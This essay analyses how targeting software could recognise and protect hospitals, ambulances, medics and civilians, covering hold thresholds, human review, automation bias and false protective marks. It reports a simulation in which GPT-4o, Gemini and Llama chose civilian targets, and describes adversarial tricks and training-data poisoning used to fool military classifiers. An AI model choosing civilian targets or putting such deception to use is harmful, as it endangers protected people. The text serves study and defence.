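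These objections apply most strongly to software that authorizes attacks. If software that can only veto attacks spares both weapons thieves, it wrongly blocks one attack, but no protected person is killed. Uncertainty about a person's status can therefore be a reason for a machine to veto an attack, even though it makes the machine unfit to confirm a target.

Article 36 raises a further concern that does apply to a veto. Once a weapon can recognize certain signs of protection, commanders may start to expect people to display them. The burden would then shift from attackers, who must establish that a target is lawful, to civilians, who would have to show a camera that they are harmless. If a system recognized raised hands, for example, people who kept their hands down could be in more danger. Designers can reduce this danger by never counting the absence of a sign as evidence that someone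 is a fighter.

Wood's main reply to the critics is that the law imposes duties on attackers, not on their equipment. A bomb cannot distinguish a soldier from a cleaner, but commanders may still use one if they choose the target and the circumstances properly. On this view, a weapon with little ability to recognize protected people and sites is lawful in places where few are present, such as the open sea.

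To test the argument, Wood imagines an enemy headquarters that contains soldiers and between five and ten civilians. A bomb would kill them all. A small armed drone that recognizes uniforms and guns would kill the soldiers and three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that if the bomb would be lawful, the drone must be too, and that the duty to minimize civilian harm may even require using it.

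The comparison is persuasive when the attacker would otherwise have used the bomb, but less helpful when the attacker would have waited or sent soldiers, who might have spared the cleaner with the mop. Cheap drones also make new attacks possible, including many for which nobody would have used a bomb. The example concerns legality, and even if the commander acted lawfully, the drone failed to recognize several protected people.

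The two sides disagree less about wounded soldiers than it first appears. Wood argues that the law judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them. A soldier clearing a trench can see and hear that an enemy is helpless, while the pilot of a fast jet cannot and is not required to. On its own, this standard would give armies a reason to fit poor sensors, but the duty to choose the least harmful feasible weapon counters that incentive.

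The ICRC replies that sending out large numbers of weapons that cannot recognize surrender or helplessness may amount to denying quarter, the crime of fighting so that no enemy survives. Wood accepts a version of this in a note, where he writes that autonomous weapons arguably need at least a minimal ability to recognize people who are out of the fight, unless commanders limit how they use them. For example, a commander could restrict a weapon to a single strike so that it could not then attack the survivors.

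The remaining disagreement is mainly about rules. Wood would decide case by case which weapon suits which mission, while the ICRC wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC's position seems safer for now, because Wood's approach requires commanders to know how often a weapon fails to recognize people who are wounded or surrendering, and nobody has published those figures.

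Wood describes a cautious program for identifying irregular fighters who don't wear uniforms. It would treat everyone as a civilian until the evidence of hostile acts was conclusive, and would look for people who are armed and aiming at friendly troops or protected persons. It would let many fighters go, including lookouts and people laying bombs. It could still kill a farmer defending his house from looters if a friendly patrol were behind the looters.

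### Language models and the law of war

Language models can at least state the rules. In *From Rogue to Safe AI* (2025), Mavi and colleagues gave eight leading models requests that openly violated the law of war. Most of the models refused. Their explanations varied in quality, but a standard safety instruction improved the explanations for most models. These requests were easy cases because their wording made the violation plain.

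In a harder test, described in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Toby Drinkall had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 act as military decision-makers in 90 simulated crises and choose targets over several turns. All three chose some civilian objects, in about 17 to 67 percent of simulations depending on the model. Llama averaged about 3.5 civilian targets per simulation and Gemini averaged 0.9. The models also tolerated more harm as a crisis went on.

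Newer models have replaced all three, so the percentages probably do not describe current systems. The differences between models still matter because a military that bought one for its general ability could have ended up with several times more unlawful choices than with another. The simulations also described each target in words, so the models did not have to judge from an image whether a building was civilian. A fuller test would give a model raw footage and an ambiguous briefing, with Ahmadi's water containers in one version and real explosives in another, and record whether it requested more evidence before recommending a strike.

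## Combining the signals and deciding when to hold back

Lists, emblems and judgment have different weaknesses, so a system that uses all three should miss fewer protected sites than one that relies on a single method. The benefit is smaller if the methods tend to fail at the same sites. Somebody also has to decide how much evidence of protection is enough to stop an attack.

### The three methods compared

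| | No-strike list | Emblem | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it catches | Known fixed sites, even at night or through cloud | Marked buildings, vehicles and computers, including new ones | Unlisted, unmarked sites with a typical appearance, and some wounded or surrendering people |
| What it misses | New clinics, vehicles, people on foot | Anything unmarked, and marks the sensor cannot read | Places and people that look like lawful targets |
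| How it goes stale | Sites open, move or change use | Paint gets dirty, digital emblems expire, marks stay up after medics leave | War changes how places look and how people behave |
| Who must cooperate | Organizations that report sites, and the military that keeps the list | Whoever displays the emblem, the authority that approves it, and the attacker | Only the attacker |
| Does it work for people who move? | Only for journeys notified in advance | For vehicles, and for medics at short range | In principle, but nobody has published error rates |

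Judgment is the only method that needs nothing from the people it protects, but it is also the hardest to get right.

### The hold threshold

Let p be the estimated probability that a target is protected. If the system attacks and the target is protected, the result is a wrongful strike, with a cost of C_miss. If it holds back and the target is lawful, the attacker has lost a strike, with a cost of C_hold. On average, attacking costs p × C_miss and holding costs (1 − p) × C_hold. Holding is better when

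p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_hold

which rearranges to

p > C_hold / (C_hold + C_miss)

The right-hand side is the hold threshold. If a wrongful strike counts 99 times as much as a wrongly withheld one, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1 percent. The threshold is 10 percent if it counts 9 times as much, and 0.1 percent if it counts 999 times as much.

The formula can also be used to find the ratio that a given threshold implies. A program that attacks whenever it is 90 percent sure that a target is lawful has a hold threshold of 10 percent, so it treats a wrongful strike as only nine times as bad as a lost opportunity, even if its developers never discussed the ratio.

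Commanders may have made a choice of this kind with Lavender, an Israeli program that searched databases for suspected fighters in Gaza. According to early reports, operators had only seconds to approve each target. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) think that account is probably wrong. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, they attribute the military's use of Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If they are right, a stricter threshold would have helped more than a longer look at each target.

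Even with a threshold of 1 percent, errors add up over a campaign. According to the White House figures that Klare cites, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war. If each had just under a 1 percent chance of being protected, about 130 would have been protected. The real number should be lower because most targets would be far below the threshold, but nobody can calculate it without knowing the probabilities.

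A probability below the threshold means only that the software has found no reason to stop. It does not make an attack lawful, and a person still has to establish that the target is a military objective.

### Who should set the weights

Engineers should not settle the ratio by default, and a drone operator with a target on the screen is in a poor position to choose it. Ministers and senior commanders could set it before an operation, with legal and medical advice, and write it into the rules of engagement. They would need more than one ratio, because holding fire on a gun that is shelling troops is more dangerous than holding fire on a parked truck, and striking a full hospital is worse than striking an empty one.

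The law supports a low threshold for holding back. Shereshevsky (2026) points out in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. A mistaken hold therefore usually breaks no rule, although soldiers can die if the target goes on to attack them.

Policy can justify holding back from a strike that the law would allow. Summers (2026) explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that, in British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike could comply with the law and a policy adviser considers whether to carry it out. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or turn local people against the force that relies on them for intelligence. Summers wants allied governments to agree which judgments stay with humans before they fully integrate AI into targeting.

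Some people reject numbers altogether. The ICRC objects to assigning them to a person's status, because status depends heavily on context. Numbers can also look more precise than the evidence supports, and the Air Force's overconfident targeting program would have passed many thresholds it should have failed. Commanders may also come to treat 0.9 percent as clearance to fire.

These objections, like others to machine judgment, are weaker when the software can only stop an attack. Any program that must either proceed or hold back also has a cutoff, whether or not anyone has stated it. When a government has put the cutoff in writing, lawyers and legislators can object that it is too high.

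Shereshevsky and the law professor Yuval Shany want more numerical limits, but for a different reason. They are concerned that software lets armies attack far more lawful targets than before. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human team might identify 100 targets in a year and an AI system 50 in a day. Their proposals include presuming that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed limit, and allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that strict limits could encourage defenders to put more of their forces among civilians, and a low hold threshold could do the same.

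### How much the methods catch together

Suppose, for illustration, that the list misses 15 percent of protected sites, emblem detection misses 60 percent and the classifier misses 30 percent. The emblem figure is high because many medical sites are unmarked. If the system holds back whenever any method indicates protection, it misses a site only when all three fail. If the failures are independent, that happens at 2.7 percent of protected sites (0.15 × 0.60 × 0.30).

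This also causes more false alarms. The next table uses assumed error rates: the list and the emblem detector each wrongly flag 1 percent of lawful targets, and the classifier wrongly flags 10 percent.

| Rule | Protected sites missed | Lawful targets held |
|---|---|---|
| Use the list alone | 15% | 1% |
| Hold if any method indicates protection | 2.7% | about 12% |
| Hold only if at least two methods agree | about 26% | about 0.2% |

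A system that treats a site as protected only when the list and the classifier agree misses more protected sites than one that uses the list alone. An unmarked hospital that is correctly listed would be open to attack if the classifier mistook it for offices.

The rule of holding back on any one indication also follows from a 1 percent threshold. If 10 percent of the buildings a system examines are protected, and only the classifier flags a building, the probability that it is protected is still about 7 percent, even after accounting for the missing list entry and emblem.

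Independence is a doubtful assumption, however. An improvised clinic in a basement is likely to be unlisted, unmarked and ordinary in appearance, all because someone set it up in a hurry. Say that 10 percent of protected sites defeat all three methods in this way, while each method's overall miss rate stays the same. Among the other 90 percent of sites, the miss rates are then:

- list: (15 − 10) / 90 = 5.6 percent
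- emblem: (60 − 10) / 90 = 55.6 percent
- classifier: (30 − 10) / 90 = 22.2 percent

All three methods fail together at about 0.7 percent of these easier sites, or 0.6 percent of all sites. Adding the 10 percent that they always miss gives 10.6 percent, almost four times the earlier figure. In the worst case, the other two methods would also fail at every site missing from the list, and the system would miss 15 percent, the same as the list alone.

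This changes which improvements are worth paying for. Halving the emblem detector's misses, from 60 to 30 percent, reduces the combined figure only from 10.6 to 10.2 percent. Halving the number of hard sites reduces it to 6.5 percent, even if each method's overall miss rate stays the same. A military could reduce that number more by asking local health workers where they have opened clinics than by buying a sharper camera.

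### What reached the people who decided

The investigated strikes give some idea of how failures combine. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups the Kunduz, Kabul and Minab strikes as preventable errors. The table adds two Israeli attacks.

| Strike | Signals that existed | What the people deciding had |
|---|---|---|
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | Correct list entry, emails from MSF | A description of another building that roughly fit the hospital |
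| Car in Kabul, 2021 | The driver's job with an aid organization, a child on the drone's video | A warning about a white Corolla |
| World Central Kitchen convoy, 2024 | Notified route and vehicles, logos on the roofs | A belief that Hamas had hijacked the convoy |
| Rafah ambulances, 2025 | Flashing lights, markings, a warning to expect more ambulances | Disputed, but included a report of a suspicious convoy |
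| Minab school, 2026 | Fence, entrances, sports field, online listings, an analyst's note | An old military label and, reportedly, general warnings about old data |

The table includes only strikes that went wrong, so it cannot show how often the signals work. Even independent methods would sometimes all fail at once, and investigators mostly study those cases. A single cause often disabled several safeguards, which is better evidence that the methods are not independent.

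Over Kunduz, the communications failure made it harder to update the crew's information and to consult headquarters. In Gaza, the aid convoy's route, vehicle details and photographs were all in one annex, so the brigade received none of them when the annex did not arrive. At Minab, the old label put the school among the targets and probably kept it off the no-strike list. It also shaped what reviewers expected to see in the images, so three more reviewers with the same label would have added little.

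Developers should find out whether two checks depend on the same database, sensor, radio link or assumption before counting them as separate. They can remove one common dependence with fairly little effort by having an analyst or a classifier identify the building before seeing its label. If the answer is "school" and the database lists the building as a naval facility, the conflict is worth investigating.

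Studying past failures could reveal other shared causes, but only if the people planning strikes can read the findings. In a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, unnamed sources complained that Central Command had "locked down" what the Minab investigators learned from interviews. Only a handful of officers had access, while commanders were still launching strikes on Iran.

### Why a missing sign is weak evidence

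We again use the group of buildings of which 10 percent are protected and, to keep the arithmetic simple, assume that no method ever flags a lawful target. Finding no emblem on a building lowers the probability that it is protected only from 10 to about 6 percent, because 60 percent of protected buildings have no readable emblem. A missing list entry lowers it more, to about 1.6 percent, which is still above a 1 percent threshold.

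If the classifier also finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.3 percent if failures are independent, but is about 1.2 percent after allowing for the 10 percent of hard sites. On the same evidence about the building, a system with a 1 percent threshold would attack if its developers had assumed independence and hold if they had allowed for the hard sites.

A check that could not run provides no evidence, so the software should not change its probability. For example, if it is too dark to read an emblem, the probability should stay at 10 percent.

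The law leads to a similar result, since a school or a house must be presumed civilian when there is doubt. The ICRC also rejects classifying objects as military in advance or in sweeping terms, except to some extent for things that are military by nature, such as tanks. It argues that an attacker must keep checking what a target is. An unlisted, unmarked truck, for example, can carry soldiers on some days and vegetables on others.

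### What should happen after a hold

Commanders need to decide in advance what follows a hold, or staff facing a long queue of blocked targets will be tempted to switch the software off. The least disruptive response is a pause. If a ten-minute delay is a tenth as bad as a lost strike, and a second look would settle the question, the threshold for pausing is about 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. A planned strike on a fixed building can usually wait much longer than that, but a vehicle may be gone within ten minutes.

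The second look should bring in new information. Running the same classifier on the next frame of the same video mostly repeats the first answer. More useful steps are to search public maps, compare older images, switch to a different camera or ask the humanitarian coordinator whether anyone has submitted a notification for the site.

A hold should end only when someone finds good evidence that the target is lawful, such as rockets fired from the building, and not just because smoke has hidden the red cross. For a hospital, ending the hold normally requires a warning as well. The second look should also cover whether the sign that caused the hold is fake.

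If doubt remains, the system should refer the case to a person who can cancel the attack and who did not propose the target. That person needs to see:

- what indicated protection, and what indicates that the target is military;
- the date of each image and record;
- which checks found nothing and which could not run;
- how long the decision can safely wait.

A single combined score would hide most of this. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes a commander who sees several options and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends from a commander whose options have narrowed before any choice is apparent. Training people to be skeptical may help in the first situation but does little in the second, because they see nothing on the screen to question.

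The American military has already written a sensible referral rule, which came out of an inquiry into a 2018 strike near El Buur, Somalia, that killed a woman and a child. The Intercept's *Attachment 3-2*, a partly censored military record, identifies time pressure as the biggest factor and recommends that senior analysts tell their teams before each shift that "accuracy is more important than speed". Staff must report any discrepancy to the task force, however far the strike has progressed, and anyone in the operations center may speak up. Software could follow the same rule by sending a referral even after a commander has approved the attack.

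No general American rule requires this of decision-support software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover programs that only recommend targets. They blame the gap on the assumption that such programs leave human judgment intact.

If nobody answers a referral, or a weapon has lost its link, the hold should stay in place, except perhaps when troops are under fire from the site. When the reviewer answers, the decision should also go to whoever maintains the target database.

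### Overtrust in machine advice

Referral helps only if the reviewer judges the case independently, and many critics doubt that this happens. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that time pressure and automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, turn supervision into rubber-stamping. Klare reports that Nilza Amaral of Chatham House likewise feared that approval could become "a mere formality". According to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control.

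Recent experiments are more reassuring about one kind of overtrust. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an airplane's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

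On the easier images, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the public did so in 9 percent. Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public when they counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups. Even at the lower rate, a system that gave bad advice about many hospitals could cause a good number of mistakes.

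Both groups rejected correct AI advice far more often, in about 45 percent of trials. Some participants may have been confident in their first answer, so the figure does not measure distrust alone. It is still worrying for software meant to protect people. Although users may trust a program too much when it proposes a target, they may ignore it when it warns that the target is a clinic. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its answer.

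A larger experiment also found more distrust than overtrust. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel using a close replica of a real AI targeting program. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they were strongly reluctant to rely on the algorithm, especially when collateral damage would be high. Shereshevsky describes what appears to be the same study, conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers, but the difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

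Given that last result, explanations may help a reviewer accept a correct warning about a school, but they may also make a mistaken target easier to approve. Designers could give the reviewer the underlying images and dates to check the explanation against.

In *Do AI Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices*, an Australian Army study, participants made decisions about lethal force in realistic simulations. The findings suggest that people may sometimes give no weight to data from an AI decision support tool, although most researchers in the field assume that they always give it some.

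None of this rules out overtrust in a real operation. Kahn and colleagues chose at random whether the advice was right, but earlier research they cite found that people make more of these errors when a system is consistently accurate. An officer who has seen a program get 500 targets right may check the next one less carefully than a cadet does in a 12-minute survey.

The West Point experiment also did not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Such errors may be more relevant to Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a September Bloomberg report that some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and that it had not done so. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies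 in it, so each side apparently relied on the other to check the data.

To prevent this, software can show which checks it has performed instead of leaving the screen blank when it has no warning to give. Reviewers can also record their own identification before they see the program's. Prompting people to verify a machine's answer independently was among the most effective remedies in the research Kahn and colleagues summarize.

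### Review time per target

Careful review may be possible even at the pace of recent campaigns, because many people can review different targets at once. In the Iran war, the interval between strikes averaged 86 seconds over the first 24 hours (1,000 targets) and about 4 minutes over 38 days (13,000 targets), but each review can take longer than that.

The same caution applies to Maven's best-known goal. In exercises, 20 soldiers using the system handled a workload that had taken about 2,000 people in 2003. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) also cites this comparison. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* reports a later objective of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If the 20 soldiers share them equally, each has 72 seconds per decision, which is still too short to compare old and new satellite images and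 search for a school's website.

No public record shows how long anyone spent on each target in Iran. According to Erfan, Bloomberg reported that staff used Maven to cut the time for building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, but his statement gives no minimum time for that decision.

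Referral makes the problem more manageable by focusing reviewers' time on the doubtful cases. With the false-alarm rates assumed earlier, a system would hold about 120 of 1,000 lawful targets. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 60 hours, so ten reviewers could finish in six. According to Erfan, Bloomberg reported that cuts had reduced Central Command's civilian harm team from ten people to one, and that no civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site. One person would need more than a week of eight-hour shifts to review the first day's referrals.

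Over the 38 days, the same rates would produce about 41 referrals a day, or some 20 hours of work, which three full-time reviewers could handle. Even if each case took two hours instead of half an hour, the command would need about ten people, the size of the team before the cuts.

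## False claims of protection

If software never attacks anything marked with a red cross, an opponent can easily stop an attack by displaying one on a military target. A soldier who sees a red cross on a rocket launcher also sees the launcher, but a program that obeys the mark unconditionally would spare it. The same trick would work against every weapon that runs the program.

Hinck and colleagues expect the radio emblems they propose to be more tempting to misuse than painted ones, because a false signal could halt an attack already under way. A false signal would also be harder to expose, because it cannot be photographed like a red cross on an ammunition truck. A drone with a poor link may never report that it turned away, so its operators would not know there was anything to investigate.

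### What the law prohibits

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely claiming legal protection. An act is perfidious only if the attacker invites the enemy's trust in that protection and intends to betray it. The article's examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. Ordinary trickery, including camouflage, decoys and misinformation, remains lawful. An army may set out inflatable tanks because they do not lead the enemy to think the law forbids an attack.

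Article 38 covers more cases than Article 37 because it does not require that anyone get hurt. It prohibits all improper use of the red cross and red crescent, deliberate misuse of other protective signs such as the white flag, and unauthorized use of the United Nations emblem. An army that paints a red cross on an ammunition truck violates Article 38, but commits perfidy only if it uses the disguise to kill, injure or capture someone. A charity's logo is not a protective emblem under Article 38, but fighters who attack from a car with such a logo are pretending to be civilians, which Article 37 covers.

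An ammunition truck painted to look like an ambulance remains a lawful target, but the fraud does not remove protection from the real ambulance behind it.

It is less clear how these rules apply when the deception works only on a machine. In the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), international law researcher Jonathan Kwik imagines soldiers wearing patterned sunglasses that cause an autonomous tank to classify them as ICRC staff, so that they can walk up and destroy it. Article 37 refers to leading an adversary "to believe" something, and a tank may have no beliefs. The soldiers may also know that the glasses work without knowing which label the software has given them.

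The rule against perfidy seems to apply most clearly when a commander relies on the software's label, because the trick then deceives a person. There is also a good reason to extend the rule to autonomous weapons, since developers would have a strong incentive to make machines ignore signs of protection if armies could lawfully feign protection to them. If the perfidy rule doesn't apply, Article 38 may not prohibit the trick either, because the glasses display no emblem that a person would recognize.

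### Documented misuse

In one well-documented case, in July 2008, Colombian soldiers posing as a humanitarian mission rescued 15 hostages from the FARC guerrillas. President Álvaro Uribe admitted that one soldier had worn the red cross emblem and apologized to the ICRC. Because the soldiers also captured two guerrillas, the operation could have met the definition of perfidy in an international war, even though its purpose was to save lives.

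In January 2018 a bomber drove an ambulance into central Kabul and killed about 100 people. Afghan officials said he had passed one checkpoint by claiming to be taking a patient to a hospital. The Taliban claimed responsibility. In January 2024, security cameras at Ibn Sina Hospital in Jenin, in the West Bank, recorded armed Israelis disguised as medical staff and civilians. The Israelis killed three men whom Israel described as militants. Israel acknowledged the raid, which closely fits the definition of perfidy if the law of war applied to it.

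The evidence from Horlivka, a Russian-occupied city in eastern Ukraine, is weaker. In The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia deploys ambulances as military transports in occupied Horlivka* (2026), Petro Andriushchenko, who heads a Ukrainian monitoring group, says Chechen fighters constantly ride in the city's ambulances. In July he published a video of heavily armed men inside one. He also says that Ukrainian forces later hit an ambulance fighters were using, and that Russia presents such strikes as attacks on medics.

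Rodion Miroshnik, a Russian envoy, made that accusation in November. According to *Ukrainian Army Treats Doctors, Medical Facilities as Strike Targets* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he said that Ukraine had "semi-officially" made ambulances and medical facilities targets. Both men speak for one side. If the video is genuine, it shows armed men rode in one ambulance, but it does not show who was in the vehicle that Ukraine hit.

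### False and unproven accusations

In October 2004 the Israeli military released drone video of a man putting a long object into a United Nations vehicle in Gaza, and said the object was a rocket. The UN agency for Palestinian refugees said it was a folded stretcher. The military then withdrew the video and conceded that it had been too hasty. Trained analysts had mistaken medical equipment for a weapon, even though they had no deadline to publish.

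The accusation about the medics killed in Rafah remains unproven. The military first said its troops had killed nine militants, and later reduced the number to six. When the military ordered its criminal investigation in August 2026, a Hebrew bulletin by Ben Kimon and Crissy for the news site Ynet reported its claim that six of the 15 dead belonged to Hamas.

Even if the claim is true, it does not show that anyone misused the ambulances. An armed group's medics are protected while they do medical work, so evidence of misuse would be weapons or fighting. The officer who led the military's 2025 inquiry said that no paramedic was armed and that troops found no weapons in the vehicles.

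### Ways to deceive each method

Painting a fake emblem is the cheapest way to make a false claim of protection. A camera can detect a red cross on a roof, but the image doesn't show who painted it or what is inside the building. People on the ground, however, can see the emblem and report it.

A digital emblem can be false even when its signature is genuine. Besides copied addresses, Linker describes a government that marks the servers it uses to censor the internet, and a hosting company that accidentally marks all its machines because some serve a hospital. A signature check would accept both emblems because the flaw is in what the issuer marked.

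Vehicles and ships can also report false positions. In June 2021, faked tracks in public tracking data showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while webcams showed them in port in Odesa. Someone could add a false medical identity to a military vessel's signal in the same way, and a weapon that relied on the signal alone could not detect the deception.

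False entries planted in a no-strike list exploit the trust between aid organizations and the people who keep the list. A party to the conflict could report an ammunition store as a clinic, or persuade a real aid organization to do so. The fraud is easier to hide in a list of 28,000 sites than in a short one. A false entry also lasts longer than a painted mark if nobody reviews it.

Altered images exploit a classifier's reliance on patterns that people may not notice. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a plastic turtle that Google's image classifier consistently labeled a rifle, even when they turned it over. An opponent could also tamper with the training images so that the finished software spares vehicles with a particular feature. Hinck and colleagues add that soldiers could learn which postures the software associates with wounds or surrender, then practice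 those postures.

Early experiments left doubt about how well such tricks work outdoors. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, compare two studies of altered stop signs. A classifier in the first study mistook every sign for a speed limit sign, while software in the second, which also had to find the sign in the scene, recognized it every time. They attribute the first result partly to the researchers cropping the images by hand. But Kwik's examples from 2024 include T-shirts with a pattern that hides the wearer from person-detection software, so software that finds objects for itself is vulnerable too.

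### Hiding or discrediting a genuine mark

The same techniques can make a protected site look like a target. An opponent could jam a hospital's radio beacon, alter its painted cross so that people can still recognize it but software cannot, or block its digital emblem. False satellite navigation signals could make a weapon miscalculate its position and check the wrong part of the no-strike list.

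An army might trick the enemy's autonomous weapons into attacking its own side's hospital, because the strike would discredit the enemy. In Kwik's fictional example, an army goes to a market in an occupied town and hands out turtles that the occupier's automatic guns mistake for rifles. The guns kill dozens of civilians, and the public outcry forces the occupier to withdraw the guns.

The army that made the turtles could deny responsibility for these deaths because it never controlled the guns, and so could the army that owned the guns, because it had not meant to shoot civilians. Kwik, in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, proposes assigning an attacker's duties according to foreseeable harm. By that standard, an army that distributes the turtles to get civilians killed has itself attacked them. Tricks with unpredictable effects are harder to judge. Boothby, in *When the Defender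 Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?*, asks whether the answer should change if one side's automatic defenses mislead the other side's weapon and no person chose the result.

Discrediting a mark takes no technical skill. Someone can falsely report that fighters have taken over a clinic, and a database may then list the clinic as both military and protected. Widespread fakes also discredit real marks, because soldiers who have seen several fake ambulances will trust the next one less.

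Liskij and colleagues warn that an invalid Oblivious Digital Token does not mean that a device is unprotected, because someone may have tampered with the token in transit. Their scheme can also give a false positive, because defenders who discover the attacker's hidden program can run it in a way that makes an unprotected computer appear to be a hospital's.

### How much a mark is worth when some are false

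Suppose that 5 percent of the vehicles on a road are real ambulances, 90 percent of those show a readable mark, and 1 percent of the other vehicles show a false one. Among 1,000 vehicles:

- 50 are ambulances, of which 45 have a readable mark;
- 950 are other vehicles, of which 9.5 on average have a false mark.

A marked vehicle is therefore genuine about 83 percent of the time (45 / 54.5). If the share of other vehicles carrying fake marks rises to 10 percent, there are 95 false marks and the probability that a marked vehicle is genuine falls to about 32 percent (45 / 140). Most marks are then false, but the probability is still far above a hold threshold of 1 percent.

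In this example, no amount of fraud could bring the share of real ambulances among marked vehicles below the threshold. Even if all 950 other vehicles carried a fake mark, 4.5 percent of the marked vehicles would be real ambulances (45 / 995). The mark would then be almost useless to the software for identifying ambulances, but one vehicle in 20 on the road would still be an ambulance. To justify a strike, the attacker needs evidence about the particular vehicle, not just general knowledge that the enemy cheats.

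### Comparing the defenses

| Defense | What it can stop | What gets past it | Risk to genuine sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Emblems that nobody authorized | An authorized issuer who marks a military asset | A clinic without a valid key looks suspicious |
| Revocation | Further use of a fake after its discovery | Fakes that nobody has discovered | Canceling a whole group's emblems exposes its hospitals |
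| Cross-checks | A false claim in a single source | A false claim copied into several sources | An unregistered ambulance fails the check |
| Human review | Patterns that fool only software | Convincing disguises | Reviewers may see fraud where there is none |
| Punishment | Fraud by people who fear prosecution | Fraud by people who do not | False accusations can excuse attacks |

Digital signatures suit computers better than vehicles. Hinck and colleagues put a standard certificate at 1 to 2 kilobytes, while a simple radio tag on a vehicle holds about 1, so the certificate would have to be shortened. They considered a blockchain, a shared record with no central keeper, but rejected it because the parties would still have to agree on who deserves an emblem. They prefer a neutral authority such as the ICRC.

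That authority could revoke a single misused emblem or all the emblems of a faction that cheats. Revoking all of them is dangerous because software would no longer recognize the emblems of the faction's real hospitals, even though the law would still protect them, and patients would suffer for a fraud they had no part in. Revoking emblems one at a time is safer, and a weapon should treat a revoked emblem as grounds for review, not as permission to fire.

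Cross-checks are more useful for confirming a mark than for rejecting one. In the example with 95 fakes, suppose that 80 percent of genuine marked ambulances appear in a register of medical vehicles, as do 2 percent of the fakes. A marked vehicle in the register is then genuine about 95 percent of the time, but one not in the register is still genuine about 9 percent of the time, well above the threshold. Linker suggests that attackers could also check whether a marked computer behaves as a hospital's would, but this check has similar limits.

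Galliott and Scholz propose checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross and logging each time a weapon stops itself. Their software would respond only to protected signs that planners did not expect. If planners had already seen a red cross and judged it false, the weapon would ignore it. This prevents a known fake from blocking an approved strike, but it gives no protection when planners mistake a real emblem for a false one.

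Human review works well against tricks aimed at software. A person looking at soldiers in the sunglasses still sees soldiers, so a disagreement between the reviewer and the classifier is a good sign of tampering. Human review works less well against a real ambulance full of fighters, which can fool both the reviewer and the classifier.

Courts have punished misuse of the emblem. In 1946 an American military court at Dachau convicted a German soldier, Heinz Hagendorf, of firing on American troops from a marked ambulance and sentenced him to six months in prison. It is "hard to conceive of a more flagrant misuse", according to a judgment reproduced by Case Matrix Network, which collects material on international crimes. The International Criminal Court can also try people for misusing the emblem if the misuse causes death or serious injury.

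Punishment has to deter both false claims of protection and unlawful attacks on real medics, but it comes late. Frankel and Magdy report that the Israeli military reviewed 150 incidents in Gaza before announcing its first criminal investigations into troops' conduct there, almost three years after the war began. Logs of the protective marks that weapons detected would help in cases of fraud and of unlawful attack.

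### Whether a machine should override a mark

The military objection is that a rule against overriding protective marks rewards cheating. If fakes work, more fighters will use them, and an army that follows the law will be unable to attack targets its enemy has falsely marked. Referring each case to a person still causes a delay, and Hinck and colleagues acknowledge that even a pause gives the defenders time to protect themselves and perhaps destroy the waiting weapon. If the weapon has lost its communications link, nobody can answer the referral, so a fake gives complete protection. Some fakes also threaten lives directly, as the ambulance bomb in Kabul did.

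The humanitarian reply begins with the strength of evidence needed to show that a mark is fake. With 95 fakes and 45 real marks, a sign of fraud would have to be about 47 times as common among fakes as among real ambulances to bring the probability that a vehicle is genuine down to 1 percent. Suppose an impressive fraud detector flags 90 percent of the fakes and 5 percent of the real ambulances. About 2.6 percent of the flagged vehicles would still be genuine, and a machine that attacked all of them would hit about 86 fakes and 2 real ambulances. A 1 percent threshold means counting each real ambulance 99 times as heavily as each fake, so the two ambulances would count for more than twice as much as the 86 fakes.

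That calculation also assumes that all 86 fakes are worth attacking, but a false mark does not prove a military purpose. Some of the fakes would belong to smugglers, or to civilians who painted a cross on their car because they were afraid.

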